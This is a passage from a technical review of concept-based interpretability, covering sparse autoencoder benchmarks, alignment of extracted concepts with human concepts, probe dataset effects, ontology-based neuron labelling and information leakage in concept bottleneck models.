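The researchers compared the scores with the judgements of three people, who rated concepts from a small language model on a scale from 1 to 5 and largely agreed. The scores' rank correlation with these ratings, where 1 means identical order, was 0.70 for inputs and 0.80 for outputs. In the more common alternative, a language model describes a concept and then guesses from the description how strongly the concept responds to each word. This method did almost as well on inputs (0.67) but barely tracked the ratings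 of outputs (0.12), which is unsurprising because the descriptions come from inputs. Its scores for individual concepts also changed too much when the researchers repeated the measurement.

Coherence is therefore a useful filter, at least for concepts that people recognise by meaning. It would probably underrate a concept such as "words that start with S", which is easy to recognise although the words are unrelated in meaning. Descriptions from language models can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found incorrect descriptions for some of the concepts that best predicted the labels of its datasets.

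Automatic and human ratings can also agree without showing which method is better. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports little difference between three sparse autoencoder designs, both when people rated the concepts and when a language model predicted activations from descriptions.

### Sparsity and practical usefulness

Most work on sparse autoencoders relies on a simpler proxy. Researchers fix the sparsity (the number of concepts active on a typical input) and prefer the design that reconstructs the activations best. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could do perfectly on this measure by giving every input its own concept. It would reconstruct the activations exactly with one active concept per input, but it would be a lookup table and explain nothing.

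SAEBench scored over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures and found that gains in reconstruction, the usual proxy for quality, did not reliably carry over to the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. One of these tests whether editing a few concepts can make a language model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there.

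Another test measures absorption, a fault that sparsity encourages. A concept may respond to nearly every word that starts with S but miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific concepts respond to those words instead. Someone who looks only at the concept's strongest examples would not notice the gaps. Larger dictionaries improved both the reconstruction and the automatic interpretability score, which tests whether a language model can predict which texts activate a concept from its own description of that concept. But as the dictionaries grew, most designs became worse at keeping concepts separate, which an analyst who checked concepts one at a time would not see.

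No level of sparsity was best on every measure. Having fewer active concepts often made the concepts easier for people to interpret, while having more improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active concepts as a compromise, and they decline to combine the measures into a single score because the weights would be arbitrary. Simpler methods outperformed sparse autoencoders on several of the tasks.

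Chanin, who had contributed to the suite, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. Both delete concepts to test how well an autoencoder separates them. When 500 concepts were deleted, the scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. This removes part of the evidence for the Matryoshka design, though not its results on absorption or the Paris test.

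Chanin also found that the automatic interpretability score for a whole autoencoder hardly changed between runs. This is compatible with the unstable scores Li and colleagues found, because averaging over many concepts cancels much of the noise. However, he could not check the score against a known truth, because his synthetic data had known concepts but no natural language for a model to describe.

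### The conflict with faithfulness

Li and colleagues found correlations of only 0.0 to 0.3 between their measures of readability and faithfulness. Readable concepts are therefore not reliably the ones that affect the output, but more readable concepts don't tend to be less faithful either. The two properties do conflict when researchers restrict the form of the whole explanation to make it easier to read.

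Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, studied this conflict by varying both objectives for the same network. Their explanations consist of a function from activations to the values of named concepts, and a weighted sum that turns these values into an output. They choose both functions, and a small subset of the concepts, to minimise

λ1 · (mismatch with the network's output) + λ2 · (mismatch between concept values and human labels)

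In the more faithful setting, the explanation has to match the network's scores for all classes, while in the less faithful one it only has to match the predicted class. The levels of understandability depend on how the explanation represents a concept. A yes or no is treated as easiest to understand, followed by a probability and then an unrestricted number. This ranking rests on assumptions about readers, not on a test of how well people understood the explanations.

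They applied this to a network that recognises scenes, using 16 or 32 concepts, a limit based on their earlier work on how many concepts people can handle. When the explanation had to match all scores, unrestricted numbers came closest to the network. The average distance for a version that distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes was 0.93 with unrestricted numbers and 4.20 with yes-or-no concepts. For 20 specific scenes, it was 2.20 and 4.12. The trade-off was less regular than the researchers' summary suggests. When explanations of the indoor–outdoor network only had to match the predicted class, yes-or-no concepts came closer (7.13 against 15.08), although neither explanation was designed to match all the scores.

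The larger surprise was how much the concepts changed. These are the three with the largest weights for "bedroom":

| Form of the concepts | Explanation matches all scores | Explanation matches the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | bed, building, pillow | cap, buffet, saucepan |
| Probability | bulletin board, counter, footbridge | counter, food, refrigerator |
| Any number | wardrobe, pitcher, flag | clock, lamp, wardrobe |

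Across the specific scenes, two settings typically shared just one of their ten most important concepts. Some of the disagreement may come from the procedure, because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed correlated concepts separately for each form, so the lists of available concepts differed between settings. That cannot explain the disagreement in the first row, where both explanations were based on the same list.

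### Whether these are the network's reasons

The network did not change between these explanations, so it is hard to see how all of them could correctly explain why it answered "bedroom". The yes-or-no version of an explanation refers to different things from the original, whereas a version that was only easier to read should give the same reasons in less detail.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that the settings serve different needs. A developer debugging the network wants to know how it arrives at all its scores, and can work with probabilities or raw numbers. An end user wants to know why it gave a particular answer, and may need a short list of concepts that are present or absent. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a single correct explanation.

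The reply is right that different questions can have different answers. In the toy network, stripes alone explain the class, while stripes and grass together explain the score. But these answers are compatible, since the shorter list is part of the longer one, whereas "cap, buffet, saucepan" and "bed, building, pillow" have no concepts in common. These two lists can be partly reconciled, because a large weight may be negative, as it was for "building". A saucepan might count against a bedroom because it suggests a kitchen. But a user who reads such a list as evidence for a bedroom will still be misled.

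A more basic limitation of the yes-or-no explanations is that they predict the network's output from human labels of what is in the picture, without using the network's activations. They can show which visible objects go with an answer, and that may be all an end user needs to anticipate the network. But such an object may only accompany what the network uses, like the watermark that always appears with stripes. Matching all the scores, as a developer would want, does not rule this out.

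## Whether an extracted concept matches the human concept it is named after

In an explanation built from human labels, the word "bed" at least means what the people who labelled the pictures meant by it. An explanation built from concept vectors requires a further inference. An analyst trains a probe to tell pictures labelled "striped" from random pictures, then takes the resulting vector to represent stripes. But the vector may respond to some other difference between the two sets of pictures.

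Analysts usually justify a concept's name by citing the probe's accuracy. *Probing the Probes* (2025) argues that accuracy is weak evidence, because probes are more likely to pick up spurious correlations than to represent only the intended concept. Probes built to exploit such correlations were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. An accurate probe can therefore have the wrong name, and checking the name requires a definition of what would make it right.

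### A definition of alignment

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) begins by describing how someone might name an extracted concept. The person has an imaginary knob for each concept they understand, such as the size or colour of an object in a photograph. They turn the knobs one at a time and watch the extracted concept values. If they can see which value changes with which knob, they can give the value that knob's name.

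To state this exactly, let G1, …, Gn be the properties that determine the input, some of which the person understands. An extracted concept value Mj is aligned if it has the form

Mj = μj(Gi, Nj)

where Gi is a single property that the person understands, Nj is independent random noise, and μj is a function that meets two conditions:

- No mixing: as long as Gi stays fixed, Mj does not change, even if someone changes all the other properties.
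- Order: as Gi increases, the average of Mj over the noise always rises or always falls.

Every concept in the person's vocabulary must also have at least one extracted value of its own. Several values may represent the same concept, such as one that gives a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, because the person can recognize that both measure temperature.

The no-mixing condition rules out entangled concepts. In the toy network, adding grass to a picture without changing the stripes changes u = (z1 + z2)/√2 by √2, so u cannot be called "stripes". Because the condition is about changes to the input, a concept cannot satisfy it merely through a correlation in the data. When watermarks and stripes coincide, a probe returns the direction (z1 + z3)/√2, which fails the condition because stamping a watermark on a picture without stripes raises the value from −√2 to 0.

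Researchers call a representation that meets the no-mixing condition disentangled. Marconato and colleagues show that disentanglement isn't enough for interpretability, although researchers often treat it as enough. For example, a value could depend only on the number of stripes, but rise until there are ten and then fall. Five stripes and fifteen might then give the same value, and nobody could say what a high or low value meant. The order condition rules this out. For a concept that is only ever present or absent, it requires only that the average value differ between the two cases.

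An aligned concept need not be faithful. In the toy network, z3 is perfectly aligned with "watermark", although the head ignores it.

The definition also depends on the person. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and gibberish in one for a patient. Two people may also attach different meanings to the same word, so labels from a public dataset do not guarantee alignment with a particular reader. Alignment does not have to be perfect, however. If a network's explanations of which apples are ripe mention "red" but never "blue", the value for blue does not need to be aligned.

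Many human concepts are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Heating a piece of metal, for instance, also changes its colour. The definition can accommodate this, because a value aligned with colour should change when the metal is heated, but not if someone holds the colour fixed by other means. Marconato and colleagues also allow mixing within a block of related concepts. For example, a network may store an object's position as a distance and an angle instead of two coordinates, and a person who thinks of position as one concept can still understand it. A block that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would be much harder to understand, and they regard which concepts belong together as a psychological question.

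Alignment is harder to measure than to define. One method fits a regression that predicts the human labels from the extracted values, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero, and checks that each value helps to predict only one label. A perfect result implies both conditions, but the method misses relations that preserve order but are not linear. Marconato and colleagues prefer to test the conditions separately, by changing one human concept at a time. This requires pictures that differ in only one concept, which Goyal and colleagues found hard to produce. No existing measure suits concepts that influence each other.

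The number of labelled examples needed depends on how the network stores the concepts. If it already gives each concept its own value, changing each concept once is enough to find the match, so 20 yes-or-no concepts take about 20 examples. If it mixes them in an arbitrary way, the analyst may need an example of every combination, which for 20 concepts means over a million examples.

### Red triangles

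In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated artificial pictures to see what happens when concepts occur together in the training data. Each picture contains several shapes, each with its own colour, texture, size and position. They made three versions of the dataset, trained a network on each, and compared the concept vectors for red and triangle by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

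| Which shapes are red | Similarity of the vectors for red and triangle |
|---|---|
| any shape, with every combination equally likely | no positive association |
| only triangles, though triangles can have other colours | slightly positive |
| all triangles and nothing else | almost as high as a concept's similarity with itself |

In the last dataset, nothing required the network to distinguish red from triangle, so it is unclear whether either name is right. Even with the first dataset, the vectors encoded more than their names suggest. The vectors for different colours tended to point away from each other because a shape can have only one colour, so the vector for red also encoded "not blue" and "not green". That makes sense for a single shape, but not for a picture that contains both a red shape and a blue one.

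The association also affected TCAV scores. One of the classes was "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. For the network trained on the first dataset, only stripes and triangle had high scores for this class across several layers, but for the network trained on the second, red also had a high score. Yet the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing a striped triangle. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red, and that the score was high because the vector for red also partly encoded the triangle concept.

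This is plausible, and Goyal and colleagues found the same fault with bars whose colour was correlated with their orientation. But perfect accuracy only shows that the network did not need red. In the second dataset every red shape is a triangle, so a network could give red some weight as evidence of a triangle without ever making a mistake. Recolouring the triangles and checking whether the class score changes would distinguish the two explanations.

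Nicolson and colleagues also define entanglement formally. The vector for one concept is entangled with a second concept if every picture with the second concept has a higher value along the vector than every picture without it. This definition is too strict for most real cases. Suppose that both probe datasets include a picture with only red and a picture with only a triangle. A vector that separates red perfectly must give the red picture the higher value, but a vector entangled with triangle must give the triangle picture the higher value, so no vector can do both. In practice, entanglement is a matter of degree, which the cosine similarities describe better than the definition does.

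A vector can also encode position. When the probe dataset had stripes only on the left of the picture, the resulting vector represented "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues detected this by splitting the vector into one part for each location in the picture and measuring the length of each part. They also tested a class defined as striped triangles on the left. The vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score for this class, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors. Analysts can therefore build such vectors on purpose to test whether a network uses position, but they will misname any they build by accident. *Probing the Probes* reports that probes designed to ignore position were consistently better aligned with their concepts.

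### What the vector is being compared with

A probe learns a contrast between two sets of pictures, so the negative examples help determine what its vector means. Nicolson and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a ResNet-50 they trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. They looked for 12 clinical concepts in the network, such as regular and irregular streaks, using a separate set of photographs that experts had labelled. They also hand-labelled three features that a network might wrongly rely on: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture.

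With random photographs as negative examples, the probes for the clinical concepts were right only 50–65% of the time. The researchers therefore switched to photographs that the experts had marked as lacking the feature altogether, and accuracy, the usual measure of a concept vector's quality, rose to 60–75%. But concepts with opposite meanings now often had the most similar vectors. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with the vectors for all other concepts. This pattern did not appear with random negative examples.

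The researchers attribute this to the two probes sharing their negative examples. Each probe had learned, at least in part, to tell lesions with visible vessels from lesions without them, a distinction that depends little on whether the vessels are regular. A similarity of 0.11 is small, but opposite concepts should have a negative similarity. An analyst could capture regularity by using irregular structures as the negative examples for regular ones.

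The explanations looked good, which makes the case troubling. The irregular and atypical concepts had high TCAV scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for many clinical concepts agreed across layers, which they often don't. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the network reasons like a doctor. Nicolson and colleagues decided that neither set of clinical vectors could support any conclusion. They trusted the vectors for dark corners, dark borders and rulers more, because those probes were 80–90% accurate and the vectors for corners and borders gave most weight to the edges of the picture. Even so, the dark-border vector mostly covered the top edge. Flipping the example pictures at random made the probes more accurate but did little to correct this.

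### Two probe datasets, two explanations

The positive examples matter just as much. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the group that wrote *UFO*, tested this by explaining one network with two different probe datasets. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were ADE20K and Pascal, both collections of photographs in which people have labelled the objects and their parts.

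The researchers first fitted a weighted sum of labelled concepts to the network's predictions. With ADE20K, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. The explanation of "corn field" included field and plant with ADE20K, and tyre, sky and dog with Pascal. The researchers then used NetDissect, which labels individual neurons with the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. For example, NetDissect labelled one neuron a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal.

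Finally, they learned TCAV vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined. Most of the probes worked well on their own dataset, but the two vectors for each concept, one from each dataset, had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". The researchers suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets' content differs. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20K's.

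A low cosine similarity does not prove that two vectors respond to different things. The toy network's directions for stripes and the watermark are at right angles, but they give the same values whenever the two properties coincide. Comparing the two vectors' values on the same photographs would have been more informative. For TCAV, however, the direction matters even when the values agree, because the head's output may depend on one direction and not the other. Two analysts with equally accurate probes could then report opposite results about the same network.

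Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. They admit that this advice is hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels and researchers tend to use whichever one is available.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

Explaining that a network recognised a bedroom by its bed implies that the network can recognise beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to detect each concept from the activations of a ResNet-18. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above those without it, and which adjusts for how rare each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes that researchers use them to explain. For a popular dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for concepts such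 as parts and colours, and 65.9% for the species.

The gap also appeared in individual explanations. The researchers took ten scenes and the five most important concepts for each, according to an existing method. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder:

| Concept used to explain "bathroom" | Score |
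|---|---|
| toilet | 39.9% |
| shower | 18.8% |
| countertop | 12.6% |
| bathtub | 11.1% |
| screen door | 9.6% |

They argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This is too strong, because several unreliable clues can together give a reliable answer. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A network could recognise bathrooms from weak evidence of toilets, showers and bathtubs without being good at recognising any of them. Comparing how well scenes and concepts are learned also favours the scenes, because the full network was trained to recognise scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of existing activations.

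Still, if the best available detector of screen doors scores 9.6%, the network's activations encode nothing much like the human concept of a screen door. They may encode something vaguer, such as a pane of glass with a straight edge, and labelling that "screen door" will lead readers to expect the wrong behaviour from the network.

### Whether readers share the labels

Even a vector that matches its dataset's labels perfectly may not match the concept in the reader's mind. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a study with 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw a photograph and marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present. The researchers used these answers to compute an explanation score for each of four scenes and took the highest-scoring scene as the prediction of the network's output. Another group saw ten example pictures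 for each scene instead of a list of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct predictions of the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The researchers had selected photographs for which the explanation gave the right answer with the dataset's own labels, so those labels would have scored 100%. The fall to about 64% came entirely from differences between the labels and what participants marked. Some of these differences were surely oversights, which become more likely as the list gets longer, but they have the same effect on a reader as a real disagreement about what a word means.

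The study is better known for its limit of 32 concepts. When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the network more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Existing methods draw on 112 to more than a thousand concepts. The limit describes what people prefer, and the study did not find a point at which explanations stop working. Predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and no participant tried the task with more than 32. The researchers expect that developers debugging a network might accept longer lists.

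### Tying concepts to organised knowledge

Another way to check an extracted concept's name is to test whether the concept relates to other concepts as people would expect. A head is part of a person, so a picture that scores highly on "head" should usually score highly on "person" too. Lee and colleagues borrow the term "ontological commitment" for the concepts and relations a system assumes, and propose checking a network's commitments against an ontology, an organised catalogue of human concepts and their relations.

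Some relations hold among concept vectors. Adding the vectors for "wood" and "green" gives something close to the vector for "tree", and "brown hair" lies close to "black hair". However, cosine similarity can express only a limited range of relations. It is symmetric, so it cannot express one-way relations such as a head being part of a person. The regions that Lee and colleagues prefer to directions can express some one-way relations, because the region for a general concept can contain those for more specific ones. The researchers still describe tools for systematic checks as an open challenge.

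A failed check may also mean either that the vector has the wrong name, as with the regular and irregular vessels, or that the vector is fine and the network has learned a different relation. For example, WordNet, a large dictionary of related words, groups animals by zoology, but clustering the concept vectors of an image classifier produced a hierarchy that seems to follow the typical backgrounds of the pictures. An explanation should report that hierarchy because it is the one the network has, and forcing the vectors to fit WordNet would hide it.

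Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, use an ontology to choose the names. Theirs is a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They trained a network to distinguish ten kinds of scene and studied a late layer with 64 neurons, 50 of which responded to at least one picture. For each neuron, the procedure was as follows:

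1. Collect the pictures that activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and those that activate it to at most 20%.
2. Link the objects that people have labelled in these pictures to classes in the hierarchy.
3. Search by logical deduction for a class, or a combination of classes, that covers the pictures in the high group and excludes those in the low group.
4. Download new pictures from Google Images, using the proposed label as the search term, and accept the label if at least 80% of them activate the neuron.

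The last step, testing the labels on new pictures, is essential. Nearly all the labels fitted the original pictures almost perfectly, but only 20 of the 50 passed on new ones. The label "paper towels, jar" classified 99.9% of the original pictures correctly, yet none of the 87 new pictures for it activated the neuron. In a further test, new pictures of the concept activated the neuron more strongly than other pictures did for 19 of the 20 labels that had passed. The exception was "building", whose neuron responded to 81% of buildings and 73% of everything else.

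Passing both tests still does not make a name unique. Dalal and colleagues repeated the procedure with two other sources of labels. CLIP-Dissect uses a model of images and text to choose from 20,000 common English words, and GPT-4, a language model, proposed labels after reading lists of the objects in the pictures. For one neuron, all three methods found a label that passed:

| Source of the label | Label | New pictures of the concept that activate the neuron | Other pictures that activate it |
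|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia hierarchy | night table | 90% | 57% |
| CLIP-Dissect | dresser | 95% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | bedroom | 98% | 63% |

Night tables and dresser drawers tend to be in bedrooms, so pictures from a search engine cannot show which of the three the neuron responds to. Based on the no-mixing condition, pictures of a night table in an empty warehouse, or of a bedroom without a night table, could help separate them. "Bedroom" is also one of the network's ten output classes, so if "bedroom" is the right name for the neuron, the neuron explains very little.

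The right-hand column points to a more general problem, that neurons respond to much more than their labels describe. Dalal and colleagues recognise this and report how often each neuron responds to other pictures. A neuron labelled "buffet" reaches 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, and they infer that a response this strong wrongly indicates a buffet in at most about 12.4% of cases. This does not follow. If 100 of 10,000 pictures showed a buffet, the neuron would respond this strongly to at most 84 of them and about 1,225 of the others, so more than nine in ten of these responses would be wrong.

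Groups of neurons are more specific than single neurons. One neuron labelled "skyscraper" responded to 99% of skyscrapers and 55% of other pictures. Four such neurons all responded together to 81% of skyscrapers and only 13% of other pictures. This supports naming combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

### A vocabulary fixed in advance

Dalal and colleagues chose a vocabulary of two million classes partly to avoid confirmation bias. An analyst who tests a short list of concepts tends to include the ones they expect to matter, and will find support for some of them. A larger list makes this less likely, but it does not guarantee names that people would choose. In a separate experiment, 265 people compared lists of concepts meant to describe the difference between two sets of photographs. They preferred lists written by people to lists from the Wikipedia hierarchy 83% of the time,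 and GPT-4's lists to the hierarchy's 63% of the time.

The effective vocabulary was also much smaller than two million, because the method can use only classes that it can link to the objects people have labelled in the pictures. GPT-4 worked from the same labels. If a neuron responds to dim light or a certain texture, both methods will name it after an object, probably one that often appears in such pictures. Similarly, an explanation of hockey arenas cannot mention ice if the probe dataset has no label for ice rinks.

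A search of this kind always returns the best match in its vocabulary, even when every match is bad. Testing the labels on new pictures reveals many of the bad matches, as it did for 30 of the 50 neurons, but it cannot provide a better label if the vocabulary doesn't contain one.

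## What to do when human concepts do not cover what the network computes

A larger vocabulary helps only if people have a concept that fits what the network learned. Suppose a network's output depends on a property H for which nobody has a concept. Two inputs can then share every property that people recognise but differ in H and receive different outputs. An aligned concept value depends only on one familiar property and random noise, so it cannot distinguish these inputs, and no function of such values can predict both outputs correctly. For this network, no set of familiar concepts is both complete and aligned.

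In practice, the severity of the conflict varies. H may correlate with a familiar concept in the data, as the watermark did with stripes, so the familiar concept recovers the output even though the network uses H. H may also have little effect on the output. If the grass in the toy network were instead a texture that nobody recognises, stripes alone would still determine the class.

Most of the evidence concerns a milder problem, where people have the missing concept but nobody has labelled it. The effect on an explanation is the same, but the remedies differ because an analyst can add a missing label but not a concept that nobody has. Some researchers have tried keeping to familiar concepts, others have tried adding an unnamed channel for whatever those concepts leave out, and others have tried extracting the unfamiliar concept to teach it to people.

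### Keeping to familiar concepts

An analyst who explains an existing network using only familiar concepts has to admit that the explanation leaves something out. A concept bottleneck model is supposed to avoid this, because its head computes the output from the named concepts alone. The network should then be unable to use H, and should lose some accuracy as a result. Often it loses less than it should because of leakage, in which extra information about the output reaches the head through the concept values.

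*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) traces the problem to the form of the concept values. A hard bottleneck passes only a yes or no for each concept, while a soft one passes a probability between 0 and 1, whose exact value can also carry other information. In the paper's example, a network must tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so a network with a hard bottleneck can only guess.

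This example uses invented numbers to show how a soft bottleneck can succeed. Suppose the head computes s = 500 × (fur − tail) and converts s into a probability of "cat" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

| Input | Fur | Tail | s | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.97 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| Dog | 0.97 | 0.99 | −10 | under 0.01% |
| Dog, after a user sets fur to 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 5 | 99.3% |
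| Either animal, after a user sets both to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Every concept value in the first two rows is correct when rounded to yes or no. The network also classifies every animal correctly, using two concepts that are useless for the task. A user would notice the fault only when trying to correct a value. In the third row, the user correctly confirms that the dog has fur, and the network changes its answer to "cat".

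Joint training encourages leaking because it minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error, where each error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the network signals the label by lowering one concept from 0.99 to 0.97, the concept error rises by about 0.02, while the label error falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to almost zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total error unless λ is above about 34.

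Leakage can also arise when training does not reward it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a concept predictor first and the head afterwards, so the predictor could not adapt to the task. The head had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers had removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The predicted probability of "four" depends on how much an image looks like a four, which differs between, say, a nine and a zero, and the head could use those differences to guess the digit's parity.

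In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A network given the true signs of the first two quantities reached 0.875, the best possible without the third. A jointly trained soft bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the sign of the third quantity, with an AUC of about 0.75.

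People interpreting such a network can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses Parkinson's disease through a concept called "increased tremors". Even if the network's predicted probability of tremors is a strong sign of the disease, this does not show that tremors themselves are a strong sign of it.

### Measuring leakage

A leaky network's concepts and outputs can both be accurate, so measuring their accuracy does not detect the leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it predict "male". The paper's leakage score compares how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the label, and averages the gaps where the learned concepts do better.

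A related measure, concept-task leakage, is the information a concept's predicted value carries about the label minus the information its true value carries. In the cat and dog example, the true value of "fur" carries no information about the label and the predicted score carries all of it, so the leakage is one bit. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four designs, each trained once. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108.

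The fourth design, ECBM, had a leakage score of only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the picture and not from its concepts, so nothing needs to leak through them. A low leakage score shows success only if the output goes through the bottleneck.

These measures also depend on how one estimates information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimate is, though they tested mostly on synthetic data.

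*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests that avoid such estimates. The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the network. The shuffled labels keep their overall statistics but are unrelated to the picture or its class, so a network that still predicts the class well must be getting its information some other way. The second test replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. If accuracy drops, the head was relying on something besides the concepts, as in the last row of the cat and dog table, where accuracy falls from 100% to chance. The paper's own model passed both tests. An earlier design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its head uses class information in continuous concept scores.

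### What a tight bottleneck costs

A hard bottleneck prevents the main kind of leakage, but perhaps not all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the data.

Hard bottlenecks are usually less accurate than soft ones, and missing concepts are only part of the reason. Havasi and colleagues point out that most concept predictors treat each concept separately, so they may give some probability to an animal with both fur and scales. The head can learn from soft scores that the two exclude each other, but it cannot learn this from hard ones. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, each from the picture and the concepts already predicted. This improved hard bottlenecks without any leakage, so an accuracy gap between soft and hard versions does not by itself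 prove that concepts are missing.

A model limited to named concepts can be much less accurate when some concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports an experiment on a dataset of 200 bird species that kept 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A bottleneck whose head was trained on the true concept labels, and so could not learn from leaked information, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with an extra unnamed channel identified 73.3%. The paper concludes that networks need some leakage to be useful, since real sets of concepts are rarely complete.

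That is a strong argument about usefulness. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that leak-free networks have no advantage as explanations when concepts are missing, because they cannot fully explain their predictions either. This seems wrong. Twenty-two concepts may not explain what makes a bird a particular species, but they determine every answer a leak-free network gives, including the mistakes. The user therefore gets a complete explanation of the network's predictions, although the network performs worse than one that leaks.

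### Adding an unnamed channel

A hybrid bottleneck model adds a residual, or sidechannel, meant to carry the missing information so that the named concepts don't encode it. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on the task with three quantities, adding one unnamed value to the two named ones. The unnamed value did not reliably represent the missing concept. Across training runs, its AUC for that concept averaged 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. It sometimes contained information about the named concepts too, and the named values still leaked information beyond their own concepts.

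The head may also come to rely on the residual so heavily that correcting a named concept changes nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes harmful leakage from a benign kind, which meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: the residual contains whatever the label depends on that the named concepts lack.
- Localisation: what each named concept contributes to predicting the label sits in the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting that concept.

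To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the error on the label when every named concept has its true value. In the bird experiment, the hybrid model had 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. Correcting concepts did not improve its answers without the extra term, but did when the term had a strong weight. With that weight, the model also predicted the named concepts about as well as the leak-free model (an average AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%).

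Even then, a correction usually leaves the residual as it was. If a user changes a bird's wings from brown to black, the unnamed numbers may still reflect brown wings. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the residual respond. Their network predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores and the residual scores. When a user moves the concept scores from their predicted mean μ_c to z_c, the mean of the residual moves by

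Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

where Σ_cc contains the covariances among the concepts and Σ_rc those between residual and concepts. With a single concept of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a single residual value, raising the concept score by 2 raises the residual by 1.

Marcou and colleagues report that their design is more accurate than competing designs when concepts are missing, and that corrections still work. They acknowledge that the residual must depend on the concepts to respond to corrections, but that if it depends on them too closely, it only repeats what they already contain.

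### How much of the prediction goes through the residual

A residual makes it easy to overstate how much the named concepts explain. In MCD, for example, the contributions add up exactly no matter what the concepts are. The most direct check is Debot and Marra's score, which is the share of predictions that stay the same when the residual's content no longer depends on the input. By a standard inequality, just 1,000 independent test inputs are enough to estimate this score to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

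Havasi and colleagues instead ask how much of the relevant information the concepts contain:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

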